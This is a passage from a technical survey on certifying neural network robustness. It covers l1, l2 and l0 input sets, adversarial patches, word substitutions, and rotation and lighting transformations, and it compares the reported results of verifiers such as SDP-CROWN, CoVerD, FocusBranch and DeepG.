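The gains are large on most networks but small on the deeper one, and the share of images verified remains far below the share that survives attack. Faster or longer optimisation would not close the gap. When Singh and colleagues solved the same relaxation to optimality with Gurobi, a commercial solver, the verified share on digits rose only from 44.6% to 45.2%, and each image took 72 seconds.

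Simplices also describe some text inputs directly. A *bag-of-words* model averages the vectors of the words in a text, so every text, of any length, corresponds to a point in a simplex with one variable per vocabulary word. Singh and colleagues tested a classifier that identifies a dish from a photo and a recipe, and allowed the recipe to change to any text. The simplex bound raised the share of predictions verified from 17.9% to 42.2%, while 84.7% survived attack.

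Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen note that the method cannot yet handle the intersection of a simplex and a box, so for images it has to ignore the valid pixel range.

### A relaxation for l2 balls

SDP-CROWN does for l2 balls what the simplex bound does for l1 balls. It keeps the slopes that ordinary bound propagation finds and improves the constant term. For an l2 ball of radius r around zero, and any lists of coefficients c and slopes g, the result is

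c · ReLU(x) ≥ g · x − r‖min(c − g, g, 0)‖₂,

where the minimum applies to each entry separately. With slopes from the triangle, ordinary bound propagation has the same expression but with the l1 norm in place of the l2 norm. The l1 norm of n numbers is at most √n times their l2 norm, so the constant can shrink by a factor of up to √n.

In the example with two inputs, c is (−1, −1) and g is (−0.5, −0.5). The constant improves from −1 to −0.707, and the bound on the disc improves from −1.707 to the exact value, −1.414. If the centre is not zero, the formula is longer and includes one extra number per layer, which the verifier tunes along with the slopes.

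For deeper layers, SDP-CROWN needs an l2 ball around the hidden values. It computes the ball's radius by multiplying r by the largest singular value of each preceding weight matrix. In an ordinary network this product can be huge, and the advantage may then disappear. Chiu and colleagues retrained all their test networks to be 1-Lipschitz, which keeps the product small, so their results cover only networks that suit the method.

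The table gives the share of 200 images that each method verified on three of the nine networks. The l2 radius was 1 for the digit network, 24/255 for the small photo network and 8/255 for the large one. Beta-CROWN adds ReLU splitting, with a limit of 300 seconds.

| Method | Digits, small network | Photos, small network | Photos, large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct under attack (upper limit) | 54% | 47% | 72.5% |
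| α-CROWN | 1.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% |
| Beta-CROWN | 36% | 35.5% | 5% |
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 29% | 36.5% | 47.5% |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% | 42.5% | 63.5% |
| Full semidefinite program | 53% | Too slow | Too slow |

On the large network, multiplying a few Lipschitz constants takes about a second and verifies far more images than five minutes of branch and bound. Training for a low Lipschitz constant helps explain this, but α-CROWN's 2.5% is still surprisingly low. Chiu and colleagues also ran a linear program with the true l2 ball as its input set and the tightest hidden ranges that the triangle relaxation allows. It verified only 9% of the digits, so the last step is not the cause of the low figure.

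SDP-CROWN verified more images than any branch-and-bound method on eight of the nine networks. The exception was the small digit network, where branch and bound with extra constraints derived from the l2 ball verified more images (41%) but took 173 seconds per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN.

### Do semidefinite programs favour l2 balls?

The formula in SDP-CROWN comes from a *semidefinite program*. This relaxation introduces a new variable for each product of two existing ones and arranges the new variables in a matrix. It requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which is always true of the actual products. The relaxation can therefore represent how neurons vary together, which the triangle relaxation cannot.

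A semidefinite relaxation can handle both l2 and l-infinity balls. An l2 ball limits a sum of squares, which is one linear condition on the relaxation's matrix variable. An l-infinity ball needs one condition, (x_i − x̂_i)² ≤ r², for each input coordinate. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) used l-infinity balls on images of digits and got much tighter bounds than linear programs did.

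Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, asked when the semidefinite relaxation is exact for l2 distances. He studied the smallest input change that brings a network's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target. The relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under fairly mild conditions, but it is usually loose for several layers. Even for a single neuron, it is loose when the starting input is −1, the target output is 1, and 0.5 ≤ ρ < 1. This failure is not specific to l2, because the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms are identical when there is only one input.

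Practical results differ by norm. For l-infinity balls, Wang and colleagues verified more images with bound propagation and ReLU splitting than a leading semidefinite verifier did, in about a thousandth of the time. For l2 balls, the full semidefinite program came within one point of the upper limit on the only network small enough for it, and SDP-CROWN outperformed splitting on the others. These tests used different networks, so they don't isolate the effect of the norm. The pattern makes sense, though, because the triangle relaxation ignores how an l2 ball links the inputs, whereas inputs in a box vary independently.

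### What each ball does to an exact solver

A mixed-integer program describes the ReLUs in the same way for every norm, so only the constraints on the inputs change. An l-infinity ball needs a lower and an upper limit for each input. For an l1 ball, the program adds a variable s_i for the size of each change, with

s_i ≥ x_i − x̂_i, s_i ≥ x̂_i − x_i, and Σ s_i ≤ r.

That makes 1,569 linear constraints for 784 pixels, which is few compared with the rest of the program. An l2 ball needs a quadratic constraint, Σ(x_i − x̂_i)² ≤ r². This constraint is convex, so the problem is still tractable once the verifier has fixed every ReLU's phase, but it is no longer a linear program. A solver that accepts only linear constraints must enclose the ball in a polytope and loses exactness. Kim and Luedtke found that their solver was faster when they introduced the variables s_i for l2 as well and limited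 the sum of their squares.

A verifier can split on the phase of a ReLU in the same way for every ball, but how it can split the input set depends on the ball's shape. Cutting a box across one input gives two smaller boxes, which the verifier can treat like the original. The smallest disc that contains half a disc is as large as the original disc, and the same is true of diamonds, so replacing each half with a ball would make no progress. The verifier can instead keep each part as the intersection of the original ball with a box, and compute bounds using the rules for the valid pixel range. Simplices are easier to split, since a cut through the midpoint of an edge and all the corners not on that edge gives two smaller simplices.

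### One network under three norms

Kim and Luedtke tested the same digit classifier with all three balls. It is a *binarized* network, in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and every hidden neuron outputs 0 or 1. It has three hidden layers with 200, 100 and 100 neurons. For ten images, one of each digit, they searched for the largest radius that a mixed-integer solver could verify, with six queries per image and an hour for each.

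They ran the solver on the plain program, then with two kinds of preparation. The first computes the exact range of each first-layer neuron over the ball, fixes the neurons that cannot switch, and carries the consequences forward. The second also looks for pairs of neurons that cannot take certain values together. The table shows the average radius verified.

| Ball | Plain program | Some neurons fixed | Pairs added |
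|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| l2 | 0.051 | 0.247 | 0.312 |
| l1 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 7.35 |

Fixing neurons multiplied the l2 radius by almost five but hardly affected the l1 and l-infinity radii. The plain program allows each neuron the range it would have if every pixel could take any value, so the solver must work out how the ball restricts the hidden neurons. It seems to do this badly when the constraint is quadratic, as it is for an l2 ball. The l1 results support this explanation. The sum of the absolute changes to 784 pixels is at most 28 times their l2 length, so an l1 ball of radius 6.35 contains an l2 ball of radius 0.227. If the ten images were the same for each norm, the plain program's l1 queries proved a larger l2 radius than its l2 queries, which reached only 0.051.

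With both kinds of preparation, the l2 queries took 41.5 seconds on average and the l-infinity queries took 44.9, over 49 queries each. These similar averages don't show that the two norms are equally hard. Kim and Luedtke chose the radii by bisection, separately for each norm and method, so each set of queries clusters near the limit of what the solver can do, and we would expect the times to be similar.

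The plain program took 98.6 seconds on l-infinity queries and 1,215.6 seconds on l2 queries, but the l2 figure covers only the 22 queries that all the methods shared. Comparing methods within those 22 is more reliable because the queries are identical. Fixing neurons cut the average time on them from 1,215.6 seconds to 9.3. On the l-infinity queries, fixing neurons made almost no difference, and the time was 100.6 seconds.

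The dual norm suggests why. If all 784 weights of a first-layer neuron are 1 or −1, its pre-activation can move by up to r times the dual norm of those weights in either direction, ignoring the pixel limits. At the radii the plain program reached, that is about 20 for l-infinity and only 1.4 for l2. Far more neurons are certain to keep their value on the l2 ball, and fixing them removes most of the search.

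These results come from one small network with step activations, so they may not carry over to ReLU networks. Nobody seems to have published a fairer test, which would verify one ReLU network on the same images under each norm, with every radius set to the same fraction of the image's safe radius under that norm.

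## What changes when only a few pixels or words may be altered?

An l-infinity or l2 ball lets every pixel change a little. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign or swaps a word in a review changes only a few entries, but by as much as they like. The *l0 ball* of radius t is the simplest model of such an attack. It contains every input that differs from the centre in at most t entries, each of which may take any value in its valid range. For colour images, t usually counts pixels, so changing all three colour values of one pixel counts as one change.

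Suppose the inputs of the small network must lie between −1 and 1. With t = 1, the l0 ball around (0, 0) is a cross of two line segments, one along each axis. On this cross, u lies between −1 and 1, so A − B is at least 0.5 and the network always predicts A. With t = 2, the ball is the whole square, and the network predicts B at (1, 1). The result also depends on the valid range. If the inputs could go up to 2, changing x1 alone would be enough to make the network predict B.

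The cross is not convex, because it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint (0.5, 0.5), where both inputs have changed. In general, an l0 ball has one flat piece for every choice of t pixels. A 28 × 28 image has 784 single pixels, 306,936 pairs, about 80 million triples and about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five. Each piece is a box with t free pixels, which an ordinary verifier can handle, but there are far too many boxes to check one by one.

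### The smallest convex set around the ball

Bound propagation only needs the minimum of a linear function over the input set, and this minimum is the same over the set's convex hull. Replacing the set with its bounding box is much worse. Any pixel may change, so the box around an l0 ball is the entire input space, and verification over it fails for any useful classifier because such a classifier does not give every possible image the same label.

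Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen found an exact description of the hull. For each pixel i, let s_i be the distance it has moved from its starting value, as a fraction of the distance to the limit on that side. If a pixel with the range −1 to 1 starts at 0.7 and drops to 0.3, it has moved 0.4 out of a possible 1.7, so s_i is 0.235. An unchanged pixel has s_i = 0, and a pixel at its limit has s_i = 1. The theorem states that the convex hull of the l0 ball contains exactly the inputs in the valid box for which

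s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n ≤ t.

Without the box, this inequality describes a stretched l1 ball, which extends further along the axes of pixels that can change more. For the small network with t = 1, the hull is the diamond from the earlier sections.

One half of the proof shows that the hull lies inside the intersection of the sets described by the two conditions. If at most t pixels have changed, at most t of the fractions are above zero and none exceeds 1, so the input satisfies both conditions. Both sets are convex, so their intersection is convex too and contains the hull of these inputs.

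For the other half, it is enough to show that every corner of the intersection belongs to the l0 ball. If two fractions at a point lie strictly between 0 and 1, we can raise one and lower the other by the same amount, or do the reverse, without changing the sum. The point is therefore midway between two others in the set and cannot be a corner. If only one fraction lies strictly between 0 and 1, the sum is not a whole number, so it is below t. That pixel can then move in both directions, so the point is not a corner either. Every pixel at a corner is therefore either unchanged or at a limit, and at most t are at a limit.

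### Adding the t largest contributions

Let a · x + c be the linear function that bound propagation produces. The *contribution* of a pixel is the most that changing this pixel alone can lower the function. For a grey pixel, it is the size of the coefficient times the room in the direction that lowers the function. For a colour pixel, it is the sum over the three colour values. With t changes available, the best choice is the t pixels with the largest contributions, so the exact minimum is

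a · x̂ + c − (the sum of the t largest contributions).

This replaces the dual-norm formula for the convex balls. Suppose three pixels have contributions 5, 3 and 1, and t = 2.

| Input set | Rule | Drop from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| l0 ball, or its convex hull | Add the t largest contributions | 8 |
| Whole valid box | Add all the contributions | 9 |
| Stretched l1 ball, without the box | Multiply the largest contribution by t | 10 |

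The stretched ball gives 10 because it includes points where one pixel receives both changes and so moves twice as far as its range allows.

The stretched ball gives much looser bounds than the hull, although the two have almost the same volume for large images. By the formulas of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, a fraction n/2ⁿ of the stretched ball's volume lies outside the box when t = 2 and the image has n pixels. That is 37.5% for three pixels but only 0.002% for twenty. The excess consists of two spikes per pixel, which together form a half-size copy of the whole ball, with 1/2ⁿ of its volume. The bounds are looser because a linear function reaches its minimum over the stretched ball at the tip of a spike, however little volume surrounds it, and each tip is twice as far from the centre as the pixel's limit on that side.

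The formula is exact only for linear functions, and the verifier still has to relax the ReLUs. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen ran this bound propagation on the first 100 test images of eight classifiers, allowing one pixel to change. It verified 94 of the 97 robust images for a fully connected digit classifier. For four convolutional digit classifiers, each with at least 93 robust images, it verified between 0 and 57 images per classifier. It verified none for the clothing and photo classifiers. The triangle relaxation is loose here for the same reason as on an l1 ball.

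### Covering many pixel sets with one query

A complete verifier has to split the ball into smaller sets, but there are too many sets of pixels to check each one separately. Calzone, which Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented at the SPLASH conference in 2023, reduces the number of checks by querying larger sets. If the label cannot change when k pixels vary freely, it cannot change when only t of those pixels vary, so one query can cover many sets of t pixels.

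Calzone chooses the large sets using a *covering design*, a collection of k-pixel blocks in which every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. For seven pixels and t = 2, the blocks {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7} and {3,5,6} contain all 21 pairs, so seven queries replace 21. The savings are much larger for real images because a block of 50 pixels contains about 2.1 million sets of five. But even a perfect covering of 784 pixels would need more than a million such blocks.

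Larger blocks mean fewer queries, but each query is less likely to succeed. Calzone tests random blocks of different sizes, estimates how often it can verify blocks of each size, and uses dynamic programming to choose the sizes with the lowest expected total time. For each block, it then gives an l-infinity verifier a box in which only that block's pixels vary. A failed proof does not establish a counterexample, because the box lets all k pixels in the block change at once, not just t of them. Calzone covers the failed block with smaller blocks and tries again. If it reaches a block of exactly t pixels, it uses a mixed-integer solver to get the final answer.

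Calzone usually finished within a few minutes but took a few hours on the hardest five-pixel instances. A mixed-integer program for the whole problem did not scale even to three pixels. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced a successor, CoVerD, which allows blocks of different sizes in one covering and predicts the distribution of sizes before building the covering. It cut the average verification time by a factor of up to 5.1.

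Both tools verify a larger set than necessary, since for a block of 50 pixels they need to cover only inputs where at most t of the 50 have changed. The sum of the t largest contributions gives exact linear bounds for that smaller set. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added it to CoVerD, verification succeeded on larger blocks and the search needed fewer of them. They tested each classifier at the largest t in CoVerD's own evaluation, using eight GPUs, a limit of five hours per ball and three runs with different random choices. The speed-ups ranged from 1.24 to 7.07, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These figures exclude balls on which the original CoVerD timed out in all three runs, so they don't measure the gain on the hardest cases.

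### Choosing the changed pixels one at a time

A covering design requires all t changed pixels to lie in the same block, which works badly when only small blocks can pass verification. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. Its search splits the ball into *nodes*, each with a focus set S of pixels and a level l. In each node, at most t pixels may change, with at most t − l of them outside S, so if exactly t pixels change, at least l of them are in S.

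When S has exactly l pixels, the search creates a child node for each remaining pixel by adding that pixel to S and raising the level by one. When S has more than l pixels, the search covers it with smaller focus sets at the same level, using a covering design so that every l pixels of S appear together in at least one set. When S has size t and the level is t, no choice of pixels remains, and a mixed-integer solver handles the node.

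To compute the linear bound for a node, we again sum contributions, taking the l largest within S and the t − l largest among all the other pixels. For example, suppose the contributions are again 5, 3 and 1, with t = 2, and the linear lower bound on the margin is 7 at the centre. On the full ball the drop is 5 + 3 = 8, so the bound is −1 and the proof fails. The search then creates three nodes at level 1, each with one pixel in focus.

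- With the third pixel in focus, the drop is 1 + 5 = 6. The bound is 1, which proves every pair that includes the third pixel.
- With the first or second pixel in focus, the drop is still 8, so the search has to go on to pairs.

Two of the three pairs include the third pixel and need no further work, so the exact solver only has to check the pair of the first and second pixels. In a real network, the ranges of the hidden neurons also shrink at each node, which tightens the relaxation. A proof at a low level saves a lot of work. For a 784-pixel image and t = 5, one node at level 1 covers about 15.5 billion sets of five pixels.

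For each image, the tool samples nodes to estimate how often it can prove them and how long that takes, then uses these estimates to choose its starting level. CoVerD with the improved bounds corresponds to always starting at level t.

Deng and colleagues compared the two on 11 classifiers of digits and clothing, using 100 images per classifier and a limit of 30 minutes per image. They first removed the misclassified images and those for which an attack had found a counterexample. The table shows the share of the remaining images that each tool verified.

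| Pixels that may change | Images left | FocusBranch | CoVerD with improved bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 849 | 98.8% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 740 | 86.6% | 50.7% |
| 6 | 646 | 56.8% | 20.3% |

When five pixels may be altered, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the remaining images for the six fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the earlier tool. For the five convolutional networks, FocusBranch verified 85.9% and the earlier tool 61.4%. These percentages exclude the images removed at the start, so they are not certified accuracies. FocusBranch certified 641 of all 1,100 network-image pairs, or 58%.

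Part of the gain comes from FocusBranch processing many nodes at once on graphics processors, which the earlier tool cannot do. On convolutional networks it seldom chose a lower starting level, so most of the improvement there probably comes from this batching. The splitting rules do help on fully connected networks. On one of them, at five pixels, the full method verified 61 of 70 images, compared with 49 when it could only add pixels one at a time and 56 when it could only use covering designs.

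Larger problems are still difficult. When three pixels could be altered, FocusBranch verified eight of nine images for a digit classifier with 34,688 neurons, in an average of 13 minutes each. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, it verified four of the five remaining images with the same number of pixels.

### Adversarial patches

A sticker changes neighbouring pixels, so an attacker has far fewer choices of which pixels to change than with scattered pixels. The usual input set contains every image made by placing one square patch of n × n pixels, with any contents, anywhere in an m × m image. There are (m − n + 1)² possible positions, which is 784 for a 5 × 5 patch in a 32 × 32 image. For each position, the set is a box in which the pixels under the patch take any value and the others stay fixed.

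Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, checked every patch position. For each position, they used interval arithmetic to compute a lower bound on each margin, then kept the worst bound across positions. They also trained their networks to have good interval bounds. The resulting certified accuracy on digits was 91.6% for 2 × 2 patches and 62.0% for 5 × 5 patches. On small colour photographs it was 51.9% and 30.3%. A certificate for a square also covers any shape that fits inside it, but not a thin line with the same number of pixels. On digits, a network trained for 5 × 5 squares had a certified accuracy of 59.7% against squares and 32.4% against lines of 25 pixels.

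Chiang and colleagues also certified networks against changes to scattered pixels, using the largest weights to bound the first layer and interval arithmetic for the rest. A network trained for this certificate had a certified accuracy of 86.8% on digits with ten changed pixels. This is well above what FocusBranch achieved on its networks with six, although their method needs only a single pass of interval arithmetic and no search. Training a network for the certificate can apparently matter more than using a stronger verifier. But the same approach reached only 25.6% on colour photographs, where a method that takes a vote over many copies of the image, each with most pixels hidden, reached 45.0%.

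Enumerating patch positions takes a lot of computation for large photographs. A 32 × 32 patch covers about 2% of a 224 × 224 image and has 37,249 possible positions. Recent methods hide the patch so that they don't have to bound its effect. They prepare a set of masks such that every possible patch lies completely under at least one mask, then run the classifier on one masked copy of the image per mask.

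Suppose the classifier gives the correct label for every masked copy of the clean image. If an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask hides it completely, so that copy is unchanged and still gets the correct label. If all the copies agree, their label is therefore correct, and if they disagree, the system can raise a warning. Checking the certificate takes a limited number of ordinary runs of the classifier and no relaxation. The certificate applies only to the whole system, including the masks, and not to the classifier on its own.

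Returning the correct label despite the patch is harder than raising a warning, so we should report results for the two goals separately. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) aims at detection, which means raising a warning. For 2% patches on ImageNet photographs, it certified 70.1% of images with a vision transformer and 73.6% with a ResNet (a convolutional network), while the best of four earlier methods certified 64.9% and 57.8%, respectively. *CertMask* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 75.5% against 2% patches with a vision transformer, compared with 64.9% for the strongest earlier method, and an accuracy of 84.5% on clean images. On a ResNet, robust accuracy fell from 68.5% to 54.3% as the mask size grew from 56 to 120.

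When a classifier gives one image several labels, the certificate can be strengthened by using the fact that the attacker must choose a single position for the patch. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) records, for each label it cannot certify individually, the positions where a patch might change that label. If three labels are vulnerable but no position allows a patch to change more than two of them, at least one will stay the same under any attack, which a count of vulnerable labels alone would not show.

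All these certificates start from a clean image, but a deployed system may receive one that already contains a patch. *MRCert* (2026) studies certification for that case.

### Word substitutions

Text classifiers usually start by turning each word into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. In a word-substitution query, each word has a list of permitted replacements, and the verifier must determine whether the label stays the same for every combination. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) allow each word to be replaced by any of its eight nearest neighbours that lie within a fixed distance in a standard 300-dimensional embedding. Counting the original word, each position has up to nine choices, so a 100-word review has up to 9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁹⁵, variants.

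The set is finite but too large to enumerate, so verifiers enclose it. The simplest enclosure puts a box around the embeddings of each word and its replacements, then uses interval arithmetic. Suppose the small network reads one word with the embedding (0, 0), whose two replacements have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). It predicts A for all three words, with a margin of at least 0.5 over B. The box around them also contains (1, 1), which is not the embedding of any word. The network predicts B at that point, so a verifier that uses the box cannot prove the property. The proof succeeds on the convex hull of the three embeddings, a triangle on which u is at most 1.

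For a linear function, we can compute the value of each permitted replacement directly, without an enclosure, and find the largest drop at each position. If every word may change, we add these drops. If at most t words may change, we add the t largest, as with pixels. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen note that their method extends to text if each word has its own embedding, with words in place of pixels and embedding coordinates in place of colour values. This version still uses a box to enclose each word's replacements. They also describe earlier methods for a limited number of changes, including one that encloses the set in a simplex and another that uses dynamic programming.

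Bouri and colleagues bound the output directly. If replacing words moves coordinate j of the input by δ_j, they limit the change in an output to

Σ M_j|δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk|δ_j||δ_k|,

where M_j is a limit on the slope in coordinate j and T_jk is a limit on how fast the slopes change. They present the second sum as a source of tighter certificates, but in this formula it can only loosen the bound. M_j limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is already a valid bound without it. The second sum would help if the first used the slope at the original text instead. Adding M and T to the training loss may still make the network more stable, and the experiments test mainly this.

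Their headline result, a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on a set of questions with ten topics, is the share of 1,000 correctly classified texts whose label did not change under one particular attack, not a count of certificates. The network classifies only 63.3% of clean texts correctly, so about 57% of all texts would be both correctly classified and unaffected by that attack. The attacks also drew synonyms from sources other than the embedding that defines the formal input set, so a certificate for that set would not necessarily cover them.

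The formal set also keeps the number of words fixed, so it excludes deletions and insertions. Verifying large language models directly is even harder. Deng and colleagues point to the models' size and nonlinear operations, and note that certified methods for such models mainly rely on votes over many altered copies of the text.

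## How are rotations, lighting changes and learned sets of inputs verified?

Tilting a camera by a few degrees changes almost every pixel of a photograph, and along the edges of objects a pixel can go from black to white. An l-infinity ball wide enough to contain the tilted photograph would also contain so much noise that no useful classifier could keep its label throughout. But the tilt has only one free number, its angle. We can therefore define the input set by the transformation, as

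all images T(x̂, θ) with θ in a given range,

where T(x̂, θ) is the image that results from transforming the original x̂ with parameters θ. A rotation has one parameter, while a shift has two, and so does a joint change of brightness and contrast.

A set with few parameters is easy to split. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, but cutting a range of angles into 100 pieces gives only 100 queries. The set's shape is hard to handle because the rotated versions of one image form a curve in 784-dimensional space, and bound propagation needs the set described by linear inequalities.

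Some transformations need no verifier because they have a finite number of settings, which can all be tested. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, ran the network on every shift by a whole number of pixels. A rotation angle can take any value in its range, so testing a list of angles always leaves others unchecked.

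### Rotating one point

Rotating the point (1, 0) by an angle θ moves it to (cos θ, sin θ). For angles up to 10 degrees in either direction, these points form a short arc, and the smallest box around it is [0.985, 1] × [−0.174, 0.174]. Most points in the box are not on the arc. For example, the corner (1, 0.174) is 1.015 from the origin, but every point on the arc is at distance 1 because rotation preserves distance from the origin.

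Splitting the range of angles at zero doesn't help, because the two new boxes together cover exactly the old one. But splitting it into four pieces of 5 degrees halves the total area of the boxes, and splitting it into twenty pieces of 1 degree reduces the area to a tenth of the original.

In the small network, let θ run from 0 to 90 degrees. Then u = cos θ + sin θ is at most 1.414, so A − B is at least 0.086 and the network always predicts A. But the box around this arc is the unit square, which contains (1, 1), where the network predicts B, so the proof fails. If we cut the range into equal pieces and put a box around each, the proof still fails with twelve pieces, where the worst lower bound on A − B is −0.0005, but works with thirteen.

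### Enclosing each pixel between two lines

A rotated pixel rarely lands exactly on the grid, so for each pixel of the new image, software finds the point in the original that would rotate onto it. It then takes a weighted average of the four pixels around that point. Each new pixel's value is therefore a curved function of the rotation angle θ, with kinks where the four neighbours change.

The simplest enclosure gives each pixel an interval from its lowest to its highest value. The MetaRoom benchmark does this for camera movement. Because this enclosure doesn't require all the pixels to share one angle, it includes images in which one pixel has its value at 3 degrees and its neighbour has its value at 9.

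Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, enclosed each pixel between two straight lines in θ instead. Their system, DeepG, finds the lower line in three steps, and they work through one pixel of a handwritten digit for angles from 0 to π/4:

1. Compute the pixel's value at a few sample angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians it is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program finds the line that stays below these samples with the smallest average gap, which is 1.07 − 0.90θ.
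2. Bound how far the line may rise above the curve between the samples. A Lipschitz constant of the difference between line and curve limits how much it can grow away from each tested angle. Testing more angles where the bound is worst gives a violation of at most 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
3. Lower the line by the sum of these two numbers. The result, 0.97 − 0.90θ, is below the curve at every angle in the range.

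Bound propagation can now continue past the pixels to θ. It produces a linear function of the pixels, then replaces each pixel with its lower or upper line, depending on the sign of the pixel's coefficient. The result is a linear function of θ alone, so its minimum is at one end of θ's range.

Lines also gain more than intervals when we split. For θ between 0 and 10 degrees, the interval for cos θ is 0.0152 wide, while two parallel lines can enclose it with a gap of 0.0038. Halving the range halves the average width of the intervals but divides the gap between the lines by four, as with the pendulum's energy. (Near a kink the gain is smaller.)

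On digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images and intervals certified 7.1%. For shifts of up to two pixels in both directions, DeepG certified 77% and intervals 0%. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tightened the enclosure further by using several lines on each side of the curve. The pixel's value then lies above the highest of the lower lines and below the lowest of the upper ones, which still gives a convex set.

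### More pieces or better lines?

DeepG is slow, and Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it for graphics processors in *Certified geometric robustness*. They proved that the best line in the first step always touches at least one sample, so their version, Super-DeepG, tries each sample with a short formula instead of solving a linear program. The second step uses a fixed grid of angles instead of the adaptive search. The processor can then handle all pixels in parallel. The table gives their results on the first 100 test images of each dataset, with the range of angles split into 1-degree pieces.

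| Rotation | Classified correctly | Certified by both tools | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ±30° | 98% | 98% | 210.7 | 0.40 |
| Small photos, ±10° | 74% | 65% | 2,389.7 | 7.58 |

Every correctly classified digit has a certificate, so no verifier could do better. The speed matters mainly because it allows finer splitting. With pieces of 6 degrees, Super-DeepG certified only 86% of the digits. Batten and colleagues' tighter enclosure reached 91% with pieces of that size, still less than the simpler lines achieved with smaller pieces.

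Splitting the range of angles into smaller pieces does not make up for a poor enclosure, though. FGV, a very fast tool that uses intervals, stopped improving once it had certified 23% of the rotated photos, even with pieces of two millionths of a degree. On networks trained specifically for FGV, both it and Super-DeepG certified about 63% of the photos in roughly a second each, FGV with 100,000 pieces per image and Super-DeepG with 1,600.

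Larger images remain hard to certify. On TinyImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network not trained for rotations. FGV reached 10% before it ran out of memory. The digit and small-photo networks had an advantage because Balunović and colleagues had trained them on randomly transformed images.

### Putting the transformation in front of the network

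Mohapatra and colleagues write the transformation as extra layers before the classifier. The extended network takes the transformation's parameters θ as input and outputs logits, so the input set becomes an interval or lp ball with one or two dimensions.

This works especially well for lighting. If a pixel has the value x, changing the contrast by c and the brightness by b gives z = (1 + c)x + b, cut off at 0 and 1. Since x is a constant, z is linear in b and c, and the cut-off value is ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). Saturation and lightness need similar formulas. Hue, the position of a colour on the colour wheel, also takes only a few ReLUs, because the red, green and blue values are each piecewise linear in hue.

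The extra layers preserve how pixels change together. Suppose a transformation of the small network's input raises x1 by t and lowers x2 by t, with t between −1 and 1. Starting from (0, 0), the extended network computes u = t − t = 0, so the margin A − B is always 1.5. The box around the same inputs is the whole square, where the margin falls as low as −0.5.

On one network for small photos, a box with a separate range for each pixel certified an average hue change of 1.7 degrees around the colour wheel. The extra layers raised this to 21 degrees, and splitting the range raised it to 58. A grid search found the first wrong label at 87 degrees on average, well beyond the certified range.

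Rotation is much harder to write this way. In the formula Mohapatra and colleagues use, an original pixel contributes to a given new pixel only within a narrow range of angles, and a straight-line bound on such a brief spike is very loose. Without splitting the range of rotation angles, the average certified rotation on one digit network was 0.627 degrees. When they split the range into half-degree pieces, the average rose to 46.24 degrees, close to the 51.42 at which the grid search found failures. They also divided each piece into 100 smaller ones and computed each neuron's range on every one, using the same relaxation for all 100 to save time.

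Wide rotation ranges also need splitting because one pass of linear bounds can prove the label for a set of images only if the label also holds for every average of those images. This is because a linear function has the same minimum on a set and on its convex hull. The average of an upright digit and the same digit on its side shows the two overlaid, which may look like something else. If the network gives that average another label, no single pass can certify the whole range, however tight the relaxation.

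Balunović and colleagues tested how much precision is lost by bounding a transformation one operation at a time. For shifts of a quarter of a pixel, linear bounds on each operation certified 14% of the images, while linear bounds on the whole transformation certified 90%. Extra layers are therefore a good choice for colour and lighting changes, and linear bounds on each pixel are a good choice for geometric ones. Super-DeepG combines the two ideas by encoding its linear bounds as a single layer at the front of the network.

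### Moving the camera

Rotating a flat picture is a poor model of a moving camera, because when a camera turns sideways on the spot, the projection stretches some parts of a road sign more than others, even though their distances from the camera stay the same. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extended the method of Batten and colleagues to this case. They assume a flat object, such as a sign or a runway, with nothing in front of it. Each pixel's new position is then a fraction whose numerator and denominator both depend on the camera's movement. The Lipschitz bound fails where the denominator is zero, but for sideways turns that happens only beyond 72 degrees.

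The table shows the share of images certified for camera rotations from 0 to 5 degrees. The tests used networks from the verification competition and 100 images per dataset.

| Camera movement | Digits | Small photos | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (the picture turns in its own plane) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Yaw (the camera turns sideways) | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Pitch (the camera tips up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |

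A classifier that determines whether a runway is visible also did badly, with 16% of its images certified for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

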